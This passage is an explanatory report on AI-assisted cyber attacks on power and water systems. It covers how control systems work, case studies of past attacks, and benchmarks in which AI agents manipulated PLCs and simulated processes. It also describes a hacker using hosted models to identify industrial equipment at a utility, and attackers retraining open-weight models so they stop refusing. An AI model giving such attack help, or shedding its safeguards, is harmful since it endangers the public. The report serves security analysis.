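# AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks on Civilian Infrastructure as an International Security Concern

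## How power and water systems are controlled, and how an attack on them unfolds

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm a population, such as power, water, health care and transport. All of them depend on computers to run physical equipment. A cyber attack on critical infrastructure is an attempt to spy on, disrupt or damage one of these services through its computers. The attack is AI-enabled when the attacker uses an AI model for part of the work. An attack becomes a matter between states when the attacker serves a government, or when the victim's government believes the attacker does.

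A utility has two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) consists of the office computers, servers and networks used for email, billing and records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. Within OT, an industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers and operator screens that run one physical process, such as pumping drinking water.

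### From the operator's screen to the pump

In a hypothetical town, the waterworks pumps treated water up into a tower, from which it flows down to the houses. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the parts of such a system. An operator works in a control room, perhaps many kilometres from the pump, at a screen that shows levels, pressures and alarms and accepts commands. She wants more water in reserve before a hot weekend, so she raises the target level in the tower from five metres to six. Engineers call such a target a set point.

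The new set point goes to a control server, which sends it by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at the pumping station. The PLC is a small, rugged computer that directly switches pumps, valves, breakers and motors. A sensor in the tower measures the water level and reports it to the PLC. The reading is below six metres, so the PLC's program starts the pump, then stops it when the reading reaches six metres. Meanwhile, the control server polls the PLC at a fixed interval (NIST's examples are five and sixty seconds), and the operator watches the level climb.

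The operator never touches the pump, and on most days she never sees it. All her information about it travels from the sensor through the PLC and the server to her screen, so an intruder who can alter messages along that path can make the plant look normal to her when it is in trouble. If the link to the control room fails, the PLC can keep controlling the pump using the sensor's readings, but it will do so even if the set point is wrong.

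Electricity grids use the same parts over a much larger area, with circuit breakers in place of pumps. A failure on a grid can spread a long way. NIST describes a scenario in which a failed microwave link leaves grid operators unable to monitor or control the system. A large generator then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance grows into a blackout that also stops the water treatment plants and pipelines that run on that electricity.

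Two things can keep a bad command from causing a disaster. The first is the safety system, separate equipment that shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous. It has its own sensors and logic, and it acts when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. At the pumping station, this might be just a pressure switch that cuts the pump's power whatever the PLC commands. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites typically have more elaborate systems. Engineers used to keep safety systems physically separate from the control system, but some modern products combine the two so that they can exchange data. Assante and Lee (2015), two specialists in industrial security, objected in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* that putting both on one network "significantly reduces the effort" an attacker needs to compromise the whole plant.

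The other is manual control. Staff drive to the station, bypass the PLC and run the pump by hand. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an FBI and EPA warning about attacks on American water utilities that July, reported that the harm to each victim depended partly on whether it could do this. Some of the utilities switched to manual control, and some told customers to boil their water, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. Customers may need to boil water because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes when pressure drops. A controller fault can therefore become a health problem even if nobody has tampered with the water treatment.

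### Why the equipment is old, and why it is online

NIST estimates that office computers last three to five years, while OT often stays in service for ten to fifteen and sometimes longer. Patching OT is slow because facilities such as treatment plants run continuously. The vendor and the operator must each test an update, and the operator must schedule the shutdown days or weeks ahead. Some OT runs on operating systems that their makers no longer patch. Many controllers lack the memory or processing power for encryption, error logging or even passwords, and an operator who installs another company's security software can lose the vendor's support.

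Some of these weaknesses exist for safety reasons. Access restrictions that suit an office network can be dangerous in a control room, where a login could keep the operator out during an emergency. Under NIST's rule, any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. Still, the result is a great deal of equipment with known flaws. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance published in January 2026 by Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, and seven foreign partners, warned that obsolete products raise the risk of severe incidents even from attackers with little skill.

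Protocols, the agreed formats in which devices exchange messages, are a separate weakness. Many industrial protocols have no authentication, so a PLC cannot check who sent a command. An intruder on such a network can impersonate a device or alter messages in transit, according to MeriTalk, a trade news outlet, reporting on February 2026 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Secure versions have existed for more than two decades, but operators have been slow to adopt them. The NCSC concedes that encryption may not be feasible in some time-critical safety equipment. Controllers last so long that one installed today with an unauthenticated protocol could still be running in 2040.

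These weaknesses mattered less while OT was isolated and ran on specialised hardware. Then standard network equipment became cheap, and managers wanted plant data in the office and remote access for engineers. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) dates the first connections between utilities' systems and the internet to the 1990s. Connections like these let staff monitor a distant site without driving there and spot a failing motor before it stops.

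Outside contractors often provide the remote link to a utility's control system. They design and install the system, then maintain it from a distance, sometimes through a cellular modem at the site, and the utility may have little idea of what they have set up. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, warns that owners whose contractors have remote access to PLCs may not realise that their systems are open to attack. Contractors also tend to reuse the same setup for different customers. The FBI and EPA noticed similar network setups, supplied by third parties, at several of the utilities attacked in July 2026, so a method that worked on one customer could work on the next.

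An intruder can also get into a utility's office IT network, perhaps through an employee's email, and move from there into OT if the two networks are not properly separated. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists this among the common causes of OT incidents, along with insecure remote access and outdated software.

### The two stages of an industrial attack

The usual description of how a serious attack proceeds comes from a paper by Assante and Lee. They built on the Cyber Kill Chain, which analysts at the arms company Lockheed Martin devised in 2011. It treats an intrusion as a series of steps, any of which a defender might interrupt. Assante and Lee added that an industrial attack needs a second series of steps after the break-in.

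Stage 1 looks like espionage. The attackers study the target from public sources, get in by a route such as a phishing email or a stolen login, and set up a way to come back, or several if they are careful. They then explore the office network and suppliers' systems, which are less well protected and hold much of what they need, including engineering files, equipment lists and details of the process. The stage ends when they break into the control system itself.

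At that point, an intruder in the water works can reach the PLC but may not know how the pipes will respond if the pump changes speed, or which threshold will trip the pressure switch. The attackers need that knowledge in Stage 2, when they build a tool for this particular plant. They test it on similar or identical equipment, which they may have to buy. Then they deliver it and set it off, perhaps while feeding false readings to the operator. Months can pass between the stages, and the victim has little chance of noticing, because the building and testing normally happen somewhere else. The signals are faint. Assante and Lee suggest, for example, that governments might detect unusual purchases of industrial equipment.

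The difficulty of an attack depends on its goal. Disabling a control system is much easier than making the process it runs do something chosen in advance, and destroying equipment predictably and repeatably is harder still. The paper's example of an attack that completed both stages is Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges. Its other case is Havex, a spying campaign that collected data from thousands of industrial sites but had no documented Stage 2.

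Assante and Lee concluded from the length of this chain that industrial networks are easier to defend than office networks. As they noted, this holds for well-built plants. If a PLC or an operator's screen is exposed to the open internet, attackers can skip most of Stage 1, and if they only want disruption, they hardly need Stage 2 either. EPA and CISA (2024) described how pro-Russian activists reached exposed operator screens at American water facilities, pushed set points to their maximum, turned off alarms and changed the passwords to lock the staff out. Pumps and blowers ran beyond their normal limits, and the utilities had to switch to manual operation. The activists needed little knowledge of hydraulic engineering to do this. The two-stage model therefore overstates what a crude disruption requires, though it describes the requirements of planned physical destruction well.

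Stage 1 can also do damage by accident, because scanning a control network to see what is on it can interrupt communications or make a device fail. Assante and Lee called this a significant risk for states in particular, because a victim that is only being spied on may conclude that it is under attack.

### Five outcomes that news reports mix up

A headline about hackers who "breached a water system" could refer to any of the following.

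| Outcome | Meaning | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Intruders copy information about the plant | Someone has the drawings and the PLC's program; the water flows as before |
| Loss of view | Operators cannot see the state of the process | The screen is blank, though the pump may be running perfectly |
| Loss of control | Operators' commands have no effect | The operator orders the pump to stop and it keeps running |
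| Interrupted service | Customers do not get what the plant supplies | Pressure falls and taps run dry |
| Physical damage | Equipment breaks, or the surroundings suffer | The pump motor burns out or a main bursts |

The distinctions follow MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques from the American non-profit MITRE. In the catalogue, "loss" means a condition that outlasts the interference, and "denial" means a temporary one. It also lists "manipulation of view", in which the screen works but shows false readings. This is arguably worse than a blank screen, because an operator who sees a blank screen knows to send someone out to look.

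None of these outcomes necessarily leads to the next. Loss of view can leave the physical process untouched and still be expensive. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of View* (2020) gives the example of the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, which lost sight of some production systems in a ransomware attack and had to switch to manual operation. Ransomware aimed at office computers can also stop service without any attack on OT, where the office and OT networks are not separate. In the July 2026 water attacks, the intruders changed passwords and network addresses on PLCs, and at least one victim also found altered program files. The reported effects ranged from lost monitoring to lost pressure and flooding. According to the FBI and EPA, their extent depended on what the PLC did, its model and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

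### Who attacks, and what they want

A state's intelligence service usually seeks information first. Assante and Lee judged that spying is often worth far more to an attacker than destruction, and that lasting access keeps the option of destruction open. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system so that the attacker can disrupt it later, for example in a war. It is hard to tell from spying because both consist of Stage 1.

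State-backed groups work with a government's support or direction but at enough distance for it to deny involvement. They are often less discreet than spies. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury blamed such actors for disrupting PLCs and falsifying the data on operators' displays.

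Criminals want money, so they sell stolen data or lock a company's computers and demand a ransom. An outage is useful to them mainly as pressure to pay. Activists want attention for a cause, and they can get it from an embarrassing disruption that they can film, so exposed equipment at a small utility suits them. Terrorists would want fear and casualties, which means causing serious physical harm, and on Assante and Lee's scale that requires the most engineering knowledge. A terrorist group without engineers therefore probably has more to gain than criminals or activists from a tool that supplies this knowledge.

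These labels describe motives, which investigators usually have to infer from evidence such as a changed password or a strange login. This is part of attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and which state, if any, is responsible. A state-backed group posing as activists will try to make attribution difficult.

### AI agents, open-weight models and uplift

The AI models discussed here take instructions in ordinary language and produce text or computer code. An AI agent is one of these models used to plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools. It can run a program, read the result and decide what to try next, with a person checking in occasionally or not at all.

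Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, so the developers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's control, so those measures stop working once someone has a copy.

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the other means available. In their August 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to produce working tools against industrial controllers. The attackers they described were also using free automation software and published information about known flaws, which were available to anyone before AI could write code. The uplift in that case is the difference between what the attackers achieved and what they could have achieved with the same software, a search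 engine and more time. The agencies did not quantify it. AI may mostly save time for an expert team, while it may allow a beginner to carry out an attack they otherwise couldn't.

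## What past attacks that disrupted services required

Measuring how much AI helps attackers requires a baseline of what attacks took without it. Investigators have analyzed several attacks on industrial sites in enough detail to provide one, though they know far more about what the intruders did than about how many people they employed or how much they spent. Most of these attacks predate AI models that could write useful code.

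### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, targeted Natanz, the plant where Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) identified two different attacks in the code. The first dates from 2007 or earlier. It took over the PLCs of the system that isolates failing centrifuges, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the control room in a loop. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas could flow in but not out, and the rising pressure strained the rotors. A simpler version followed in 2009. About once a month, it changed the rotors' speed, alternately driving them a third too fast for fifteen minutes and slowing them almost to a halt before speeding them up again.

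Programming Stuxnet probably took fewer resources than the rest of the operation. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, by Symantec, the security company that did much of the early analysis, estimates that a core team of five to ten people worked for six months, not counting testers, managers and whoever built a replica of the target to practise on. Langner reasoned that the replica must have been a working group of Iran's own model of centrifuge, running on real uranium hexafluoride, because both of Stuxnet's attacks have quite different effects on empty machines. The attackers also needed to know the plant almost valve by valve. Since its control network had no internet connection, they infected the systems of contractors, who carried the malware in on laptops and USB sticks.

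The Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant reported a cost of one to two billion dollars, which it traced to the former CIA director Michael Hayden. The malware researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen have doubts about the figure, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek.

Despite the effort behind Stuxnet, its effect remains uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used international inspectors' reports to show that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, more than a tenth of those at the plant. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but this centrifuge model often broke without sabotage, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months. Langner estimated that Stuxnet set back Iran's nuclear programme by two years, while Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber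 Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, put the delay at under three months.

The damage was modest partly because the attackers chose to limit it. Langner thinks they could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once but wore them out slowly so that Iranian engineers would blame themselves. Iran could have absorbed a sudden loss anyway, since in the summer of 2010 it had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in stock and 4,000 running.

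Slayton, a scholar of technology and security at Cornell, concluded that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that most of the attackers' spending went to intelligence. A reviewer for the ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. That seems fair, since few attackers need to sabotage a secret plant for years without its owners noticing.

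### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which is based on interviews with the companies' staff, several people operated circuit breakers remotely, and the attacks on the three companies began within half an hour of each other. The US government later attributed the attacks to Russian state actors.

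The attackers prepared for about nine months. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the American electricity industry's threat-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the SANS Institute, a security training company, traces the operation back to March 2015. The attackers emailed infected Office documents to staff, stole passwords, and used them to enter OT through the companies' remote-access connections, which apparently did not require a second proof of identity. Each company ran different control software, so the attackers had to learn three systems. They then needed no special malware to turn off the power. They locked the operators out of their workstations and opened breakers at 27 or more substations from the operators' own screens.

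The attackers' most specialised work went into slowing the repairs. They wrote firmware, the built-in software of a device, that permanently disabled the converters linking the control rooms to the substations. E-ISAC judged with high confidence that the attackers had tested their tools first, probably on their own equipment. They also wiped computers, tampered with backup power supplies and, in one case, flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not get through.

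After nine months of work, the attackers cut power for only a few hours. The companies switched to manual operation, and outages lasted up to six hours, according to SecurityWeek. Even if all 225,000 customers had lost power for the full six hours, the total would be 1.35 million customer-hours. E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole as low, although the companies themselves would have called it high or critical. The companies were still operating under constraints when CISA published its account two months later.

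Attackers struck again on 17 December 2016, at a single transmission substation near Kyiv. They cut off about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption, for an hour, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. Malware opened the breakers, a step people had carried out manually in 2015. Dragos, the industrial security company that named the malware CrashOverride, concluded in *CRASHOVERRIDE* that the malware's makers had designed it as a framework for attacks on other countries' grids as well.

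A team that builds its knowledge of grid equipment into reusable software only has to acquire that knowledge once, which should make the next attack easier. In *Anatomy of an attack*, Slowik (2018) criticized analysts for focusing on the malware and neglecting its prerequisites. The attackers still had to break into the control network and get the software onto the right machines before it could do anything.

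The attackers also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when they detect a fault. Dragos later interpreted the blackout as a first step towards an attack on that protection. Operators hurrying to restore power might have re-energised unprotected lines, which could have burned out expensive transmission equipment. The attackers may have intended this damage, but their attempt to disable the relays failed and the outage lasted an hour.

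### A safety system in Saudi Arabia

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia worked their way from the office network to the plant's Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers and loaded them with malware now known as Triton. To write it, they had to reconstruct a protocol that the manufacturer had never published, and they very probably had a controller of their own to practise on. The controllers had a physical key switch that would have blocked the reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes.

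The attackers still made mistakes. Triconex controllers use redundant processors that check one another. When a check failed in August, the controllers treated it as a fault and shut the plant down. This shutdown led to the malware's discovery, unlike a similar one in June. Nobody was hurt, and the plant resumed production. The US Justice Department later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, so this attack probably had a state's resources behind it too.

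The intruders' ultimate goal is unclear. Disabling a safety system does not cause damage by itself. To cause an explosion or a gas release, they would also have had to push the process into a dangerous state, which requires control of the ordinary PLCs and a good understanding of the chemistry. The accidental shutdowns ended the operation before it became clear whether they had either.

### Poland, December 2025

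The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes destructive attacks in the country on 29 December 2025, a day of snowstorms. The targets were at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

The attackers entered the farms' networks through firewalls that allowed remote login from anywhere on the internet with only a password. Companies in the sector commonly reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen account could have given access to many of them. The attackers then disabled control equipment that still had its factory passwords, partly with automated tools. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believed the attackers had enough access to disrupt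 generation, but its analysis showed that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

Intruders had been in the large heat plant's network since March. In the spring they stole its password database and showed close interest in the industrial systems. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was behind the spring and winter activity. In December the attackers released a wiper, malware that destroys files. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines. It stopped a slightly altered version later that day, and the plant kept supplying heat.

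The attackers used a different wiper against the manufacturing company. CERT Polska thought a language model had probably written much of the script. One function was apparently meant to be faster than overwriting each file completely, but it was significantly slower.

An attack on a second, smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, came to light only later. It came closer to physical sabotage. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers used one of the wind farms to enter a private mobile data network that a grid operator uses to communicate with remote equipment. A misconfiguration let any device on that network connect to any other. The attackers found a PLC at the heat plant with a factory password and spent a week exploring from there. On 29 December they stopped several other PLCs and locked them with a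 new password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting by about 7:30 in the morning, while the intruders were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity. Maintenance was under way that day, so plant staff first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made an error. CERT Polska needed more than three months to reconstruct the attack, partly because the attackers had wrecked the PLC they came in through.

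The attackers were probably a capable group. CERT Polska linked their infrastructure to a cluster called Static Tundra, which other analysts tie to Russia's FSB security service, while The Hacker News (2026) noted that the security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed to a different cluster. Yet the damaging steps were fairly simple. An attacker can stop a turbine by halting its PLC while knowing very little about turbines, but would need to know much more to break one.

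### Disruption on a small budget

The attack that most affected the public required no knowledge of industrial equipment. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide got into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carried nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The group got in with one password for an old remote-access account that had no second factor. It stole data, locked computers and demanded a ransom. The company itself halted the pipeline because it feared that the infection would spread to the OT that controlled it. The pipeline stayed shut for about five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and petrol stations across the south-east ran dry. Colonial paid about 4.4 million dollars, of which the Justice Department later recovered roughly half.

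The criminals did not need to control the pipeline's valves to disrupt service. The pipeline was physically undamaged, and restarting it depended mainly on the company's confidence in its own systems. It is debatable how much of the disruption to attribute to the attackers, though this makes little difference to drivers.

Attackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards found an even simpler method in November 2023. They looked for PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics that were reachable from the internet and still had a default password, or none. One of these controlled a pressure-boosting station at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where the screen began to display an anti-Israel message. Staff took over manually and the water kept flowing. The same campaign left about 180 homes in rural western Ireland without water for two days. US authorities eventually counted at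 least 75 compromised devices, including at least 34 at US water facilities. The attackers didn't need a test rig or any study of the victims' pipes, and they are not known to have used AI.

### Between access and harm

| Attack | What it is known to have taken | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Five to ten core programmers for six months, inside knowledge, a working replica | None |
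| Ukraine, 2015 | About nine months, several people at the controls, custom firmware | Up to six hours without power |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Purpose-built grid malware | An hour without power |
| Triton, 2017 | A reconstructed protocol, probably a test controller | None |
| Poland, 2025 | Months of access at one plant, a week at another, many factory passwords | None |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | One password and ransomware | Five days' shutdown, fuel shortages |
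| Unitronics, 2023 | Internet access and default passwords | Two days without water for about 180 homes |

Money and skill gave attackers precision, or at least a chance of it, but did not consistently lead to greater public disruption. Attackers who wanted precision faced obstacles that a stolen password does not remove.

One requirement is knowledge of the particular process. Slayton pointed out that much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial plant is never written down. Engineers pass it on to one another, so an intruder cannot copy it from a server, and obtaining it may require human spies. For example, an attacker who wanted to burst a water main might learn the layout of the pump and pipes from the waterworks' drawings, but not that the operators always open a certain valve slowly because the main has burst before.

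Plants also have interlocks, which are built-in rules that block unsafe actions, such as starting a pump while its outlet valve is closed. An intruder with enough access can rewrite interlocks that are part of a PLC's program, but malware cannot rewrite hardware interlocks like the pressure switch at the waterworks. Natanz shows that an attacker can turn protective equipment against the plant, but only after learning in great detail how it works. Langner thought the older Stuxnet attack was so intricate that a small change in the plant's configuration could have made the attack useless.

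Staff can also limit an outage by switching to manual control, and a full water tower gives them time to do so before the taps run dry. An attacker who wants a long outage has to hinder repairs as well as disrupt the plant, which is why the intruders in Ukraine destroyed converters and those in Poland changed passwords and network addresses. Staff had backups and could operate manually, so this delayed recovery by hours at most. A utility that has cut its field staff or never tested its backups might take much longer to recover.

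Like Slayton, Langner thought that building Stuxnet took a state's resources, but he denied that an attack on ordinary civilian infrastructure would. Power plants and substations use standard designs and products from a handful of vendors, so attackers can give up precision and reliability and hit many sites with the same method. Slayton's argument about unwritten knowledge applies best to attacks that seek a precise effect at one plant, while Langner's applies best to those that seek a crude effect at many. The attack on the Polish wind farms was close to what Langner described, because the attackers exploited the same weak logins and factory passwords at some 30 sites on one day. But they broke mostly communications equipment. To damage the turbines or transformers, they would have had to learn how the protection at those sites behaved, and there is no sign that they had.

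## Which parts of an attack AI makes easier

To stop or damage the pump at the hypothetical waterworks, an attacker has to find the utility's equipment, get into its network, move through the office computers, recognise the industrial equipment, understand its documentation, write tools for it and work out what to make the pump do. Each step requires different knowledge, and AI models can supply much of it for the office part of the attack but less as the attacker gets closer to the pump.

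### From the internet to the office network

Finding exposed equipment took little skill even before AI. Search services scan the internet and list the devices that respond, so an attacker only had to know what to look for and which results were worth pursuing. An AI model can name the controllers that waterworks commonly use and sort thousands of results by clues such as company names. But a scan rarely shows what a controller is connected to, so one that seems to belong to a waterworks may run a fountain.

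To get in, attackers used to need a convincing email in the victim's language or the ability to exploit a flaw in something like a firewall. Models can write fluent, personalised emails and turn a published description of a flaw into a working script. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security testing company Frenos, says AI has shortened this step for people who could not have written the script themselves. Models are less useful against a login that requires a strong password and a second proof of identity, unless the attacker can trick an employee into giving both away.

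Once inside, an intruder needs to know how office networks manage accounts, which machines trust one another and where people tend to leave passwords. Models have had plenty of material to learn this from, because public manuals and hacking tutorials cover it thoroughly. Office systems also return detailed error messages, which an agent can use to correct its mistakes. In the summer of 2026, University of Toronto researchers used an open-weight model from 2025 to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. On a test network, it found known flaws and misconfigurations and adapted as it moved, according to the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS (*自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报*, 2026).

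AI models still make mistakes in hacking tasks. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that participants in an in-person hacking contest complained of flawed reasoning, invented facts and code that did not work. A failed attempt that would waste a few minutes in a contest may set off an alarm in a monitored network, and the agent usually cannot tell that it has.

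### Recognising and understanding industrial equipment

A hacker who knows only office networks may overlook an industrial server because he doesn't recognize its name or isn't looking for industrial equipment. A model can match the name to a product and explain what the product does. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, Anthropic's model Claude identified an industrial gateway for a hacker who had shown no previous interest in operational technology (OT). Recognition is perhaps the stage where a model makes the most difference for the least effort, because the attacker doesn't even have to know what to ask. But a product name does not establish whether the gateway can start and stop pumps or only passes readings to the office, so the model's answer on that point may be a guess.

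AI can help attackers understand industrial equipment faster. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks says that attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or study technical manuals. A model can read a manual in seconds and answer questions about it. It can also read a plant's engineering files if the attacker has stolen them.

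AI models are much better at reading information about industrial equipment than at operating it. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and four other models, which newer ones have since overtaken, on digital substations, where the devices that protect and control the grid communicate over a network. Several models listed the devices and voltage levels in configuration files almost without error. When they had to change settings on simulated equipment, they often tried to write to read-only values. They could use the terms of the substation standard but could not reliably match them to the right action. Ready-made tools for the substation's protocols removed much of this difficulty, including for open-weight models. An expert who builds such tools can therefore pass some of his skill on to people who lack it, much as the makers of CrashOverride built their knowledge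 of grid equipment into software.

Product documentation also contains little about how a particular utility has set up its equipment. The engineer who programmed the waterworks chose which of the PLC's numbered memory locations holds the pump's speed, and the choice may be different in the next town. Without the project files, an agent has to find the right location by changing values and watching what happens. On a live plant, the operator might notice any of these changes.

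### Writing tools and designing a physical effect

Writing software for industrial controllers used to require a programmer who knew their protocols, and the makers of Triton had to reconstruct a protocol that was not public. Free software libraries now handle many common protocols, and an AI model can write a script that uses them. In the Siemens case that the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA described, the attackers did this and disguised their scripts as monitoring tools.

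*Real Package, Wrong Controller* (2026) examines a typical error, in which code for a PLC relies on a genuine software package that does not fit the manufacturer's controller. Such a script will usually fail, but an agent that can test it against the target has a chance to correct it. That chance depends on the controller. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents network access to four commercial PLCs without telling them which protocol each one used. On two of the PLCs, most attempts ended before the agent had obtained a single valid reading.

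Causing the physical effect is the hardest part, because the attacker has to predict how the process, its control program and its safety system will respond. Zhou and colleagues tested this too, by connecting their PLCs to simulated processes such as water tanks and a heater. They gave each agent a description of the process and a harmful state to cause and hold for thirty seconds. Agents changed a value that the process depended on in 137 runs, but in 62 of those they failed to cause the harmful state or hold it for long enough. In some runs the control program pushed the process back towards normal, and one task required the agent to overfill one tank while keeping another about half full.

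The runs that succeeded are more worrying. The agents worked out by experiment some of what attackers used to learn through months of preparation, and they did better when they received more detailed readings from the process. Zhou and colleagues concluded that obscure protocols and undocumented settings are a weakening obstacle to attackers and that nobody should rely on them. But the simulated processes were simple, no operator was watching, the researchers reset everything after each run, and the simulated tanks could not burst. At a real waterworks, an agent would have no sensor data showing that a main is old and weak. It might also not know about a pressure switch that is wired directly to the pump and isn't on the network.

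### Four effects behind "lowering the barrier"

Officials and journalists often say that AI lowers the barrier to attacking infrastructure. The phrase covers four separate effects, each of which benefits different attackers: experts work faster, novices can do things they could not do before, software acts without supervision, and one group can attack many targets at once.

Speed helps intelligence services and state-backed groups most, because they already have the skills. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that human limits explain the modest record of cyber operations in war. Analysts can study only so many targets, operators can write only so many exploits, and a team needs time to replace a tool once it has used it. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to loosen these limits. TrendAI's *How APTs Are Weaponizing Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) describes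 groups aligned with China already using generative AI to improve exploits and build malware.

AI will not make some of an expert team's work much faster. To find out how long a bearing lasts at the wrong speed, the team may have to run a real pump until it fails. Bahrami and colleagues cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another in operations of this kind. A team that uses AI to skip weeks of testing may end up with a weapon that has too little effect or too much.

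The skill that AI gives novices matters to activists, minor criminals and terrorists without engineers. They have the most to learn from a model but are the least able to tell when it is wrong. In the hacking contest, the participants who knew the most about such contests were especially likely to lose trust in the AI's answers. A beginner attacking the waterworks might accept a false memory location from the model and spend a day changing values that do nothing. The largest practical gain may therefore go to moderately skilled groups, which can check the answers but could not have produced them. CBINEWS reported a similar view from John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, who expects groups a level below the leading states to acquire capabilities that only those states used to have.

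In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of attack and estimated how much the AI of late 2025 increased the expected losses from each. In their estimates, neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. Language models standing in for experts produced most of these estimates, and Murray and colleagues present the results as illustrative. They excluded hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure from the start because they considered them unrealistic, so their models cannot show whether AI is making such attacks realistic.

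Autonomy helps groups that are short of people. A criminal gang with more stolen passwords than its members can test can let agents try them overnight. Autonomy might also help where attackers cannot stay in contact with their software. Stuxnet's makers had to program its decisions in advance because the control network at Natanz had no internet connection. An agent inside such a network could in principle adapt to what it found, but it would need a model small enough to run on the computers there. But states that want a limited effect have a reason to keep a person in charge, because an agent meant only to monitor a plant might damage it.

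The ability to attack many targets at once is most useful to attackers who do not care which victim they hit, including most criminals who want a ransom and most activists who want a video of the attack. It is also useful to a state that wants hidden access to hundreds of utilities before a war, but less so to one that needs to disable a specific substation on a given night. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for an increase in risk. One explanation their simulated experts gave was that attackers who try more often are more likely to attract the police. An activist group has little to fear from the police if it works from a country that tolerates it.

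### Why open-weight models matter

Developers' safeguards on the models they host are imperfect, and the Monterrey hacker did much of the work with hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The safeguards still give a company a chance to notice an attack and stop it.

An attacker can retrain a copy of an open-weight model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and can run it on machines where nobody else sees those requests. The developer cannot recall the copy if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Secrecy may matter more to a state-backed group than the lack of refusals, because a request to a hosted model could reveal the group's next target to an American company.

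An attacker who uses an open-weight model gives up some capability, but how much depends on which hosted model it is compared with. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 brought about the harmful state far less often than OpenAI's GPT 5.5, but about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Large open-weight models also need expensive hardware, and an attacker who rents it still depends on a company that can cut him off.

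Attackers can exploit many weaknesses at utilities without the best AI model. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, advised people to worry less about the newest models and more about those already in circulation, CBINEWS reported. Blocking misuse of a hosted model delays attackers until an open-weight model can do the same work. The delay helps if utilities use it to change passwords and take controllers off the internet.

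### How small gains multiply

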